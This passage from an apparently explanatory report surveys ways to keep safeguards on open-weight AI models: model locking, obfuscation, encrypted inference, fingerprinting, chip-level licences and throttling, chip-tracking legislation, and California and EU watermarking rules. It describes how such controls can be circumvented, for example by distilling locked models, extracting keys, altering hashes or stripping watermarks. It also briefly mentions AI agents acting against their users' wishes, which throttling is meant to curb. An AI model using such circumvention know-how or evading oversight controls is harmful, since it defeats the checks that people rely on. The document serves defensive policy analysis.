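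HPNN doesn't work well on large language models, which can lose many neurons without getting much worse. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, found that wrong keys caused only slight damage in most of their tests. Their own method protects the neurons that matter most and shuffles their outputs instead of changing their signs. Part of a language model computes

Y = σ(XW₁)W₂

where X is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a simple function. LLA uses the secret key to define a reordering, K, and replaces W₂ with KᵀW₂, where Kᵀ reverses the reordering. An authorised chip applies K during the calculation and gets

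σ(XW₁)K · KᵀW₂ = σ(XW₁)W₂

because K and Kᵀ cancel out. On any other chip, the values arrive in the wrong order. LLA also mixes the protected values together, so that an attacker can't restore most of the model's ability by finding the few most important positions.

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models with about 4 or 8 billion weights, and all four were unusable without the key. They then gave automated attacks up to two hours per attempt to find the correct order of the protected neurons. The attacks put at most 86% of the neurons back in the right place when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. A version that flipped signs, as HPNN does, was weaker, and the attack recovered the entire key for one of the models in several settings. A key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1% to the computation.

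The lock needs a chip with an extra circuit to do the reordering, so it wouldn't work on the computers people already own. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could use distillation to replace the whole locked part of the model. If everyone downloads the same locked file, every authorised chip has to supply the same key, so extracting the key from one chip would unlock every copy.

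Model locking also doesn't keep a separate filter attached. It controls which chips can run the model, but someone with an authorised chip could still leave out the filter unless the chip checked the software too. Locking applies only to models whose developers choose to use it, whereas other proposals would have chips check any workload, whoever made the model.

### Using differences between ordinary chips

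Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, looked for locks that work with existing chips. Some chips can calculate quickly with number formats that others don't support. The developer can fine-tune a model to work well in one format and badly in another by reducing

E₁ + λ(ε − E₂)²

where E₁ is the model's error in the approved format and E₂ is its error in the unapproved one. The second term pushes E₂ towards a high target, ε, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

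In a test of this lock, a small image-recognition model was 90% accurate with the approved 16-bit numbers but about 28% accurate after conversion to 8-bit integers. The lock failed when both formats used 8 bits. Accuracy in the approved format dropped by 41 percentage points, to 47%, and accuracy in the other format was only 6 points lower.

Clifford and colleagues describe a "soft lock", which makes a model inconvenient but not impossible to use on chips that lack an approved feature. Those chips can imitate the feature in software, but in their test this slowed a language model with 2.7 billion weights to a little over half its normal speed. Retraining removed some of the locks after about five passes through the data, though others left lasting damage.

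A hard lock scrambles the weights with a code derived from the chip. One such code is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and some different GPU models share the same code. Wrong codes also produce normal-looking weights, which slows down guessing because the attacker has to run the model to test each guess. Tiny manufacturing differences between chips can provide much longer codes, which would be infeasible to guess.

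Clifford and colleagues state that none of these mechanisms provides security on its own. They assume that the attacker has the locked model but not the approved hardware. This assumption could fit the theft of a model meant for a hospital scanner, but it doesn't fit a public release, where every intended user has an approved chip. Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking could improve safety outside niche applications, and warn that it may be too expensive for smaller developers.

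### Hiding where the filter ends

Cryptographers have studied a way to protect the check in software alone, called program obfuscation. It rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but people can't work out how it works. If a developer could obfuscate a model and its filter together, users couldn't tell where one ended and the other began.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is the strongest form of obfuscation with a good theoretical basis. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of the two they have after obfuscation. Cheng and colleagues prove that a developer can release a model that works only with permission, provided this kind of obfuscation exists for that class of models and nobody can forge the permits.

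That theorem doesn't make the method practical, and Cheng and colleagues expect a full solution will probably take years of research. Developers can already use ordinary obfuscation tools, which rearrange a program's code and add distractions. These tools hardly slow the model down, but they haven't been proven secure, and a determined expert may be able to undo the changes.

Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop people from training another model on the answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Cheng and colleagues show that an attacker can make an accurate copy after collecting about

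N = C(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

authorised answers. Here d measures the complexity of the possible models, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance of failure, and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error requires four times as many answers. To prevent copying, the owner has to limit how many answers each user gets, which would be awkward for a model that people are supposed to use freely.

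This matters more for a licence than for a filter. If the filter works, the attacker collects only permitted answers, and a copy trained on those may lack the knowledge the filter blocked. But the copy would have no filter, and its new owner could fine-tune it on the missing material.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption would let a user run a model without ever decrypting it. If Enc(a) is the encrypted form of a number a, the scheme provides operations ⊕ and ⊗ such that

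Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b) decrypts to a + b, and Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b) decrypts to a × b

A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and the developer can approximate its other operations using these two. The user's computer could therefore do the whole calculation with encrypted weights and an encrypted prompt, producing an encrypted answer.

The developer can add a check either when the prompt is encrypted or when the answer is decrypted. In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, only the owner can decrypt answers, and does so only for inputs with valid permits. In Casper and colleagues' version, only the developer can encrypt prompts, through an online service. Either arrangement could support a filter that users can't skip, but users would have to contact the developer for every request. They would also lose some of the privacy that leads people to run models themselves, because the developer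 would see the answer in the first scheme and probably the prompt in the second.

This is too slow to be practical for large models. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at between 1,000 and 100,000 times, so an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between about three hours and twelve days. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can practically handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 30,000 times that size.

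### OML and its fingerprints

Cheng and colleagues call their goal OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". People could download and run an OML model themselves, but it would work properly only with the owner's permission, and the owner could charge for each use. For each input, the user would send the owner a code derived from it and receive a permit that worked only for that input.

The definition compares the protected model's answer with the original model's. The difference must be no more than a small limit, ε_utility, when the permit is valid, and must exceed a larger limit, ε_robust, when it is invalid. The protected model should also run almost as fast as the original.

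A permit doesn't necessarily make the model safer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the code could be a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the input without revealing it. The owner could then control who used the model and how often, but couldn't tell a homework question from a request for help with a crime. To judge the content, the owner would have to see the prompt or include a filter in the protected program.

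OML 1.0, the version developers can use today, detects unauthorised use but doesn't prevent it. It trains fingerprints into the model, each made up of a secret question and an unusual answer. Companies that want to host the model sign a licence, report every use and put up money as collateral. Inspectors send some of the secret questions to public AI services. If a service gives the expected answer but has no record of authorising that request, the company has broken the licence and loses its collateral.

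If a company fails to report a share α of its requests, the chance that it escapes detection after n secret questions is

(1 − α)^n

If inspectors ask 50 questions, a company that hides 10% of its requests has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. Cheng and colleagues found that a model with about 7 billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. In models with up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. If only 25 of the inspectors' 50 questions still worked, the company's chance of escaping would rise to about 7%.

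Fingerprinting could work against a business that offers the model to the public and has money at stake. It can't detect someone who runs the model at home, because inspectors can't query that person's copy. Even when fingerprints expose a company, they show only that it used the model without permission, not what its customers did with it.

### One leak is enough

Changing the key doesn't help once somebody has extracted and shared the decrypted weights. Researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. As Pogorelec notes, nobody can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has stolen the chip's signing key.

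The risk grows with the number of machines. If each has an independent chance q of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak among n machines is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the chance q of a leak from each machine is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5% with 50 machines and 63% with 10,000. The real value of q is unknown and would vary greatly, since a bank has much less reason to attack its own server than a hacker has to attack a home computer. An attacker can also choose the weakest machine. Trusted hardware therefore suits a small group of known customers much better than the general public.

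Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could store the encrypted weights until a stolen key, a mathematical breakthrough or a powerful enough quantum computer makes it possible to decrypt them. That may not matter much for a model that is obsolete within two years, but some knowledge stays dangerous for longer.

Another drawback is the need for suitable hardware. Of the ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024, only NVIDIA's H100 and H200 had a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also have one, but many people run open models on whatever computer they own. Somebody also has to operate the key service for as long as people use the model.

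### Whether a locked model is still open

The answer depends on what people want from openness. Cheng and colleagues compare their "open-access" models to ordinary compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works. By that standard, an encrypted model that anyone can download and use could count as open, but it isn't open-weight because users can't read or change the weights.

A locked model can still keep a customer's data private, but if it has to renew its permission to run, whoever grants that permission can switch it off. Quantization, merging and fine-tuning all need access to the weights. A developer could approve a program that does some of this inside the protected area, but users could then make only the changes the developer had anticipated and allowed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings as possible uses of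 such hardware.

Casper and colleagues discuss locked models as a possible step in a staged release. A developer could first give an encrypted model to a few dozen organisations, look for unexpected uses and improve the filter. It could then publish the weights if the risks seemed acceptable, or stop renewing the organisations' permission if they didn't. Unlike an ordinary open release, this would let the developer change its mind, unless the weights had already leaked.

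Another option for the early stages is to split the model, with some layers running on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The user can't run the whole model alone, and the developer can withdraw its part at any time. But data has to pass between the two parts for every word the model writes, which slows it down. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and that researchers don't yet know how much of a large model has to stay hidden.

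A staged release works only if the developer learns something from the early stages. If trusted hardware hides prompts and answers from the developer, it would have to rely on what customers chose to report, or persuade them to share some of their logs. Customers who chose the locked model for privacy might well refuse.

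## Could chips refuse to run or train certain models?

Engineers could build AI chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party authorizes them to run, but nobody has shown that a chip can reliably tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Most designs also need new hardware, which would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread.

Unlike encryption or model locking, a control in the chip would apply to anything the chip runs, including a model released with no safeguards. Most people who propose such controls want to limit the training of very large models or verify treaties between governments. They are less concerned with models people have already downloaded, and this affects what their designs can do.

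### Signatures and licences

The strictest design is workload approval, in which a chip runs only programs that an authority has signed. It resembles Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers that checks the signature on startup software before running it. A regulator would examine a program and its weights, compute a hash of the files and sign the hash with a private key. The chip would hold the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. Before each job, it would recompute the hash, check it against the signature and refuse to run the program if the two didn't match.

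*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a hardware control that would let large training runs start only after every required party had signed. Nobody has built a prototype of this control, which would work like the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons.

An expiring licence instead allows a certain amount of work, whatever the program. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a system that would work roughly like this:

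1. The licence provider signs a small file that contains the chip's ID number, a serial number and the amount of work allowed.
2. The chip checks the signature to rule out forgeries, the ID to rule out licences for other chips, and the serial number to rule out licences it has already used.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new licence.

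The meter could count calculations, energy or data sent to memory. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. A licence for 900 trillion cycles would let a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second work continuously for about a week.

Intel On Demand already makes customers buy licences to unlock certain features of a chip. A RAND proposal for AI chips would cut performance to 1% when a chip's licence expired.

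An attacker might try to bypass the meter or the part that slows the chip. To make this harder, the researcher James Petrie proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some circuitry that the chip needs, and causes errors when its allowance runs out. According to Ansari, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

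### A second processor that watches the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a secure processor beside the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the idea for ARIA, a British government research funder, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines ways to build FlexHEG into new chips or add it to existing ones.

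The secure processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and sits between the chip and the rest of the computer. It monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out, and can stop work that breaks a rule. If somebody opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The same hardware could enforce many rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists limits on calculations and dataset size, checks on a model's architecture, and licences. The processor could also help a company prove what its chips had done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a chip's memory with the job its owner declared, without revealing the contents to the inspector.

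Passing all the chip's data through the second processor would slow the chip, but nobody yet knows by how much. Ansari also points out that a single secure processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who breaks it defeats the whole system. The designers are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

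### Slowing AI work down

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip gradually by restricting its access to its own fast memory. They are worried partly about AI agents that act against their users' wishes, so they put the controls in circuits that software can't reach.

A model uses a chip's memory differently when it reads a prompt than when it writes an answer. In a simulation of an NVIDIA A100, shrinking one of the chip's caches, which hold recently used data, to an eighth of its size reduced reading speed by up to 80% but hardly affected writing speed. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly reduced writing speed by 80% but hardly affected reading speed. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a thousandth of a second, and the extra circuits were tiny.

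An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long. Ma and Forzani argue that this would allow time to investigate, which makes sense for a runaway agent in a data centre with staff on duty. It would do little to stop a person who wants one dangerous answer, because a 10-second wait would become 50 seconds.

Their design also needs a separate trigger for slowing the chip, which could be a detector on the chip or a signed order from a trusted authority.

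### How would a chip recognise a forbidden model?

A regulator could give every chip a list of hashes of forbidden models, but the list would be easy to evade. Changing one weight out of a trillion would give the file a completely different hash and leave the model's behavior almost exactly the same. Quantization changes nearly all the stored numbers, so many people would get past the list without meaning to.

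The chip could instead check for weights close to those of a forbidden model. That might catch a lightly fine-tuned copy, but it would also flag harmless models descended from the same original. It would miss a distilled copy, whose weights may look nothing like the original's.

A list of approved models avoids these problems because an altered file has no valid signature, but it burdens every legitimate user. A reviewer who spent one hour on each of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted would need more than 900 years of full-time work. Fine-tuning is even harder to approve because the weights change at every step. The authority would have to approve the training program instead, and somebody would have to inspect the data, because the same program can train a model on support tickets or on instructions for making a weapon.

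The chip could also check what a model does, but the calculations look much the same whether the model is helping a chemistry student or a poisoner, so the chip would need something like a second model to read the prompts and answers. Like the guard models that developers already release, this second model would use memory and time, make mistakes and need updates. It would also need each model's vocabulary to turn the token numbers that the chip handles back into text.

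Simpler measurements, such as power consumption and network traffic, can distinguish broad types of work. Ansari describes classifiers that used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy. If a classifier were right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, and 100 of 10,000 jobs were forbidden, it would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 permitted ones. Researchers haven't systematically tested these classifiers against people who disguise their work, and Scher and Thiergart expect classification from signals like power use to be difficult when a government is trying to cheat.

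Some designs don't require chips to recognise what they are running. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still send out text, but they couldn't efficiently join a much larger training run, which requires chips to exchange huge numbers of weight updates.

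| Design | What decides whether the chip works normally | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workload approval | A signature on the exact program and weights | Users need new approval for every change |
| Expiring licence | The amount of work done | Harmful and harmless work count the same |
| FlexHEG | Whatever rules the secure processor enforces | Extra hardware, plus the weaknesses of the chosen rules |
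| Dynamic throttling | A separate detector or authority | Harmful work continues slowly, and the detector may be wrong |

Limits on the amount of computing suit enormous training runs, but misusing an open model can take very little. The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours. A one-week licence for a single chip allows 168 hours, nearly five times as much. O'Gara and colleagues recommend aiming these controls at the few companies that train the most advanced models, and leaving startups and academic researchers alone.

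### What exists and what needs new chips

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, ranging from ready to use to only an idea. The methods that are ready mostly rely on people and companies. Inspectors can visit data centres, governments can restrict exports, and cloud companies can keep records and turn customers away, all without needing the chip itself to block a model.

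Ansari found that on-chip meters, off-switches and FlexHEG all still need research. Ansari gave an even lower rating, "speculative", to requiring several parties to sign each training run, partly because nobody has worked out what should happen when one party doesn't respond.

The H100 already has some features that a licence system could use. It has secret keys built in at the factory, checks the signature on its own firmware and counts the calculations it performs. However, the counters are meant for finding faults, and people can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers the counters the weakest option against a determined attacker.

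Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work began now, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Developers could release several more generations of open models before then.

Adding controls to existing chips could be quicker. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one form of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. But 17 months later, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research, and strong physical security could take several years. Owners would also have to let someone open their machines and install the hardware.

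### Old chips, home computers and other makers

Chips without these controls will keep working after chips with them go on sale, so someone who wanted to avoid the controls could buy an older chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that companies keep making more chips without the controls, so each year of delay adds to the computing power the controls don't cover.

Governments could apply the rules only to high-end AI chips for data centres, which made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite. This would spare most people, but it would also exempt the gaming cards and laptops that run smaller open models. Some companies have already bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them to train AI, against NVIDIA's terms of service.

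The largest models are harder to run outside a data centre. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory with its weights stored at 4 bits each, or at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Controls on data-centre chips could therefore affect such a model much more than one with 8 billion weights, until somebody distils the larger model's abilities into a smaller one.

Controls also have to resist tampering by the chip's owner, whereas security features usually protect the owner from outsiders. Ansari argues that it's enough for tampering to leave visible signs, as with the seals that international inspectors use at nuclear sites. That could work in a data centre that inspectors visit, but nobody will check the seals on millions of home computers.

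The approach also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production of advanced processors in 2023. If other countries build their own factories, their chipmakers could leave the controls out. Ansari warns that production may stop being so concentrated in about the time it takes to develop the controls and deploy them widely. Chip design is already becoming less concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI working on their own chips.

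People can also split training among many places. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, using ordinary internet connections, which makes limits on the connections between chips less effective. Scher and Thiergart add that someone might secretly spread one large training run across several groups of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Fine-tuning an open model, by contrast, often takes only one machine.

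### What Congress is considering

The US Chip Security Act is meant to catch people who smuggle American AI chips into China and other restricted countries, not to control what the chips run. Text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad that reveals whether someone has illegally diverted them. An earlier draft from the committee would have allowed methods ranging from on-site audits to electronic location checks.

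Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval the Act needed. By December 9, it was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

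In October 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of ways to check where chips are. Its author Jacob Feldgoise explained the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They reviewed methods including GPS and video inspections, but only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four conditions.

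In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time t, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A reply that takes 2 milliseconds therefore comes from at most 300 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the location, to within about 20 miles at best according to CSET, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that someone who copied the chip's key to a chip in another country could fake the reply.

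The CSET team also compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a follow-up, and said pings have serious limitations.

The industry disputes whether such checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that NVIDIA staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats Foster's account from *MIT Technology Review*. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

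A later announcement by NVIDIA makes Foster's account more believable. On November 30, the company said that businesses outside the US that rent out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA gave no start date. This suggests that NVIDIA can track chips when customers cooperate, which is easier than tracking chips whose owners want to hide them.

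Knowing a chip's location also reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location, but a region-locked chip would still run any model in an approved country.

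### Who would control the chips?

Chips that report on their work could also be used to spy on their owners. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the reports might expose trade secrets, and that regulators with too much information and power could restrict personal freedom or legitimate business. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is reasonable for location checks, since the server only needs to learn roughly where the chip is. FlexHEG would similarly let a company prove facts about its training without revealing its data or weights. Checking what people ask a model is much more intrusive, because a system has to read their requests.

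Chipmakers could use the same controls to increase their market power. O'Gara and colleagues present it as a benefit that companies could enforce their own terms of service, for example by stopping customers from using cheap gaming cards for AI training. Those customers might have to buy more expensive chips instead. FlexHEG's designers recommend basing the secure processor on open-source designs, which outsiders could inspect and other makers could use. This would make hidden features less likely, but it wouldn't settle who gets to issue licences.

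Whoever issues the chips' licences could use them for political pressure. For example, a government could shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute by refusing to renew their licences. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable, and considers this the main objection to remote shutdown. One reply is to require all or most of a group of governments to approve each licence.

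If renewing an expiring licence required every government's approval, any one government could shut down the chips by refusing to sign. Renewals would also be more likely to fail by accident. If five governments must all sign, and each has an independent 1% chance of missing the deadline, about 5% of renewals will fail. If any three signatures are enough, only about 1 in 100,000 will fail. A thief would also have to steal three keys, not one, to issue false licences. But three governments acting together could still cut off the other two.

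Attackers would also target the systems that issue licences. Anyone who stole the signing keys could unlock chips worldwide, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut them down.

The controls could also disrupt legitimate work even if nobody attacked them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms that are rare on each chip would become frequent across a large cluster. If each of 10,000 chips gave one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have nearly three false alarms a day. If each alarm permanently disabled a chip, as the fuses in FlexHEG could, the owner would lose about a tenth of the chips every year.

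## What do laws require, and what do developers do?

California and the European Union now require hidden marks in AI-generated content, and California asks for marks that are permanent or very nearly so. These rules don't cover filters or refusals. Developers of the most popular open language models report few safeguards that could survive changes to the weights, apart from filtering their training data.

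### California's permanent mark

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024, amended it in 2025 through AB 853, and rewrote much of it through SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026. The Act requires AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text, to carry a "latent disclosure", a mark that software can read but people don't notice. Under the new text, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible.

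The Act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. It now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, including small developers. It may also apply to a hobbyist who alters a model and publishes the result, but the Act doesn't specify how much someone must change to have "produced" a system.

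The mark must identify the developer and the system's version, give the date and time, carry a unique identifier, and show whether the system created or altered the content. A mark in the weights can meet only some of these requirements. Watermarks that developers train into image decoders put the same short message in every picture, so they can identify the model but not when someone used it. Separate software could add the time, but a downloader can leave out that software. The Act also accepts a link to a permanent web page with the required information, but nobody would update that page when a model runs offline on a home computer.

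Developers must also offer a free public tool that checks content for their marks. But anyone trying to remove a mark could use the tool to see whether the attempt had worked. The Act lets developers limit access to prevent misuse, though tight limits would make the tool less useful to everyone else.

From January 1, 2027, large social media platforms and search engines will have to look for information about where content came from and show it to their users, but only if that information follows widely adopted standards. The best-known standard is C2PA, which attaches a signed record to a file. As TechInformed points out, C2PA makes tampering evident but doesn't stop anyone from removing the record. A watermark that only its developer can read would be harder to remove, but platforms wouldn't have to look for it. In a more durable version of C2PA, a watermark helps software find a copy of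 the record stored elsewhere, but someone has to store that copy when the model makes the picture.

People who speak through AI voices have good reason not to want a mark, which could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes a disability rights group that raised this concern. SB 1000 therefore exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029 and sets a $50,000 penalty for developers who falsely claim the exemption. But if a developer released such a voice model with open weights, anyone could download it and use it for something else.

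### When a licensee removes the mark

Under California's original *AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the Business and Professions Code, developers had to require their licensees to keep the marks working. A developer who knew a licensee had disabled them had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. This rule was in force for less than two months, from August 2, 2026, until SB 1000 replaced it.

A developer must now tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants the licence. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, including any copies, and to report which it did. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports doing neither, the developer must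 inform the state's Attorney General.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that developers don't have to monitor what licensees do. The industry group TechNet had objected in June that the bill made developers police other companies' compliance. The final version puts more of the work on the licensee, but only after the developer learns of a change to the model and knows who made it. Developers of open models will rarely know that a model has been changed or who changed it, since people can download and alter it without contacting them.

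### What happens to an altered upload

If someone downloads an open image model, removes its watermark and uploads the altered version to a hosting site in January 2027, three parties may have legal duties.

The original developer does not have to act until it knows about the change and can identify the person responsible. If it then sends a notice on the last permitted day, the uploader has four more days to respond, so the altered model could stay online for a week without anyone missing a deadline. If the uploader uses a false name, the developer may never have to act.

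The uploader must comply after receiving a notice, and may also count as a developer under the Act's broad definition. The penalty for developers is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so leaving the model up for 30 days could cost $150,000. Collecting that from an anonymous person in another country would be hard.

AB 853 added a ban that applies to hosting sites, and SB 1000 left it unchanged. From January 1, 2027, a site that lets Californians download a model's code or weights must not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the required marks. The Act doesn't define "knowingly" or require sites to test what they host. A site would probably know if the model was advertised as unmarked or the original developer complained. If the uploader says nothing about the watermark, the site may have no reason to suspect a problem.

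A site could test an uploaded model by generating a few pictures with it and running them through the original developer's free verification tool. That would be practical for popular image models, but only if the site knew which model the upload came from. It would also be a large job for a platform the size of Hugging Face.

The ban may affect unaltered models more than altered ones. It makes no exception for models released before 2027. SB 1000 also removed the user threshold, so a site can no longer assume that a small developer's model is exempt. The technical reports for generators such as FLUX and Wan mention no marks. If these models have none, a site that knows this may have to remove the models or argue that marking them wasn't technically feasible.

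It is also unclear whether a model complies if its marking software comes as a separate file, as Stable Diffusion's originally did. Such a mark is far from "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, but a site could argue that the system places marks when people run it as supplied.

The Act can make unmarked models harder to find and riskier for businesses to distribute, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

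### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content* explains that the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Article 50 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention changes to the model.

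The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. It now also covers established services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as Jonniaux (2026) reported in *AI Act* the day before the deadline.

The legal duty falls on whoever provides the system, who may not be the developer of the model inside it. A company that builds a customer chatbot on an open model must mark the chatbot's answers. It can add a decoding-time watermark on its own server, even if the model has no mark in its weights. Like guard models, the law can therefore work well for businesses that use open models.

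It has less effect on people who run models for themselves. A separate part of Article 50 requires users of AI systems to label deepfakes, but IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the AI Act leaves out personal, non-professional use. A mark in the weights would help most with such use, because the person running the model has no duty to add one.

### What became of marks in the weights

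A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with Article 50. Companies that sign it can use its measures to show compliance, while others must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

The first draft, from December 2025, gave model developers a larger role. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that developers were expected to build machine-readable marks into their models. For open-weight models, the draft suggested marks "encoded in the weights during training", which would make compliance easier for companies building on those models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*.

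Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the final code, published on June 10, 2026, "softened" the requirements for marking at the model level. The main measures are now signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark that people can't perceive. Software outside the model can add both.

The code generally calls for at least two layers of marking because, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), no single technique can currently meet all four of the Act's requirements. If someone strips the metadata from a picture, for example, the watermark may still be there.

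Neither signed metadata nor a watermark added by separate software works well for a downloaded model. To sign metadata, software needs a secret key. If the developer included its key with the model, anyone could use it to sign anything, including real photographs. If it didn't, users would have to sign with their own keys, and anyone who wanted unmarked pictures could skip signing. They could leave out the watermark just as easily.

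Text has even less protection. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code allows a single layer of marking, and it requires a watermark only for passages longer than 200 tokens. For an open language model, that layer is either software that users can skip or a mark in the weights that ordinary fine-tuning can erase.

Softening the rule was reasonable for text, since Gloaguen and colleagues had found no durable watermarking method. It is harder to justify for images, because a watermark in an image decoder is easy to add and would still label the pictures of everyone who didn't try to remove it.

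IPTC reports that the code also requires signatories to add contract terms forbidding users to strip metadata from AI-generated content. A service can enforce such terms by closing accounts, which the developer of an open model cannot do. Signatories must also keep existing metadata, as far as feasible, when their systems transform marked content.

### Which open-weight developers signed

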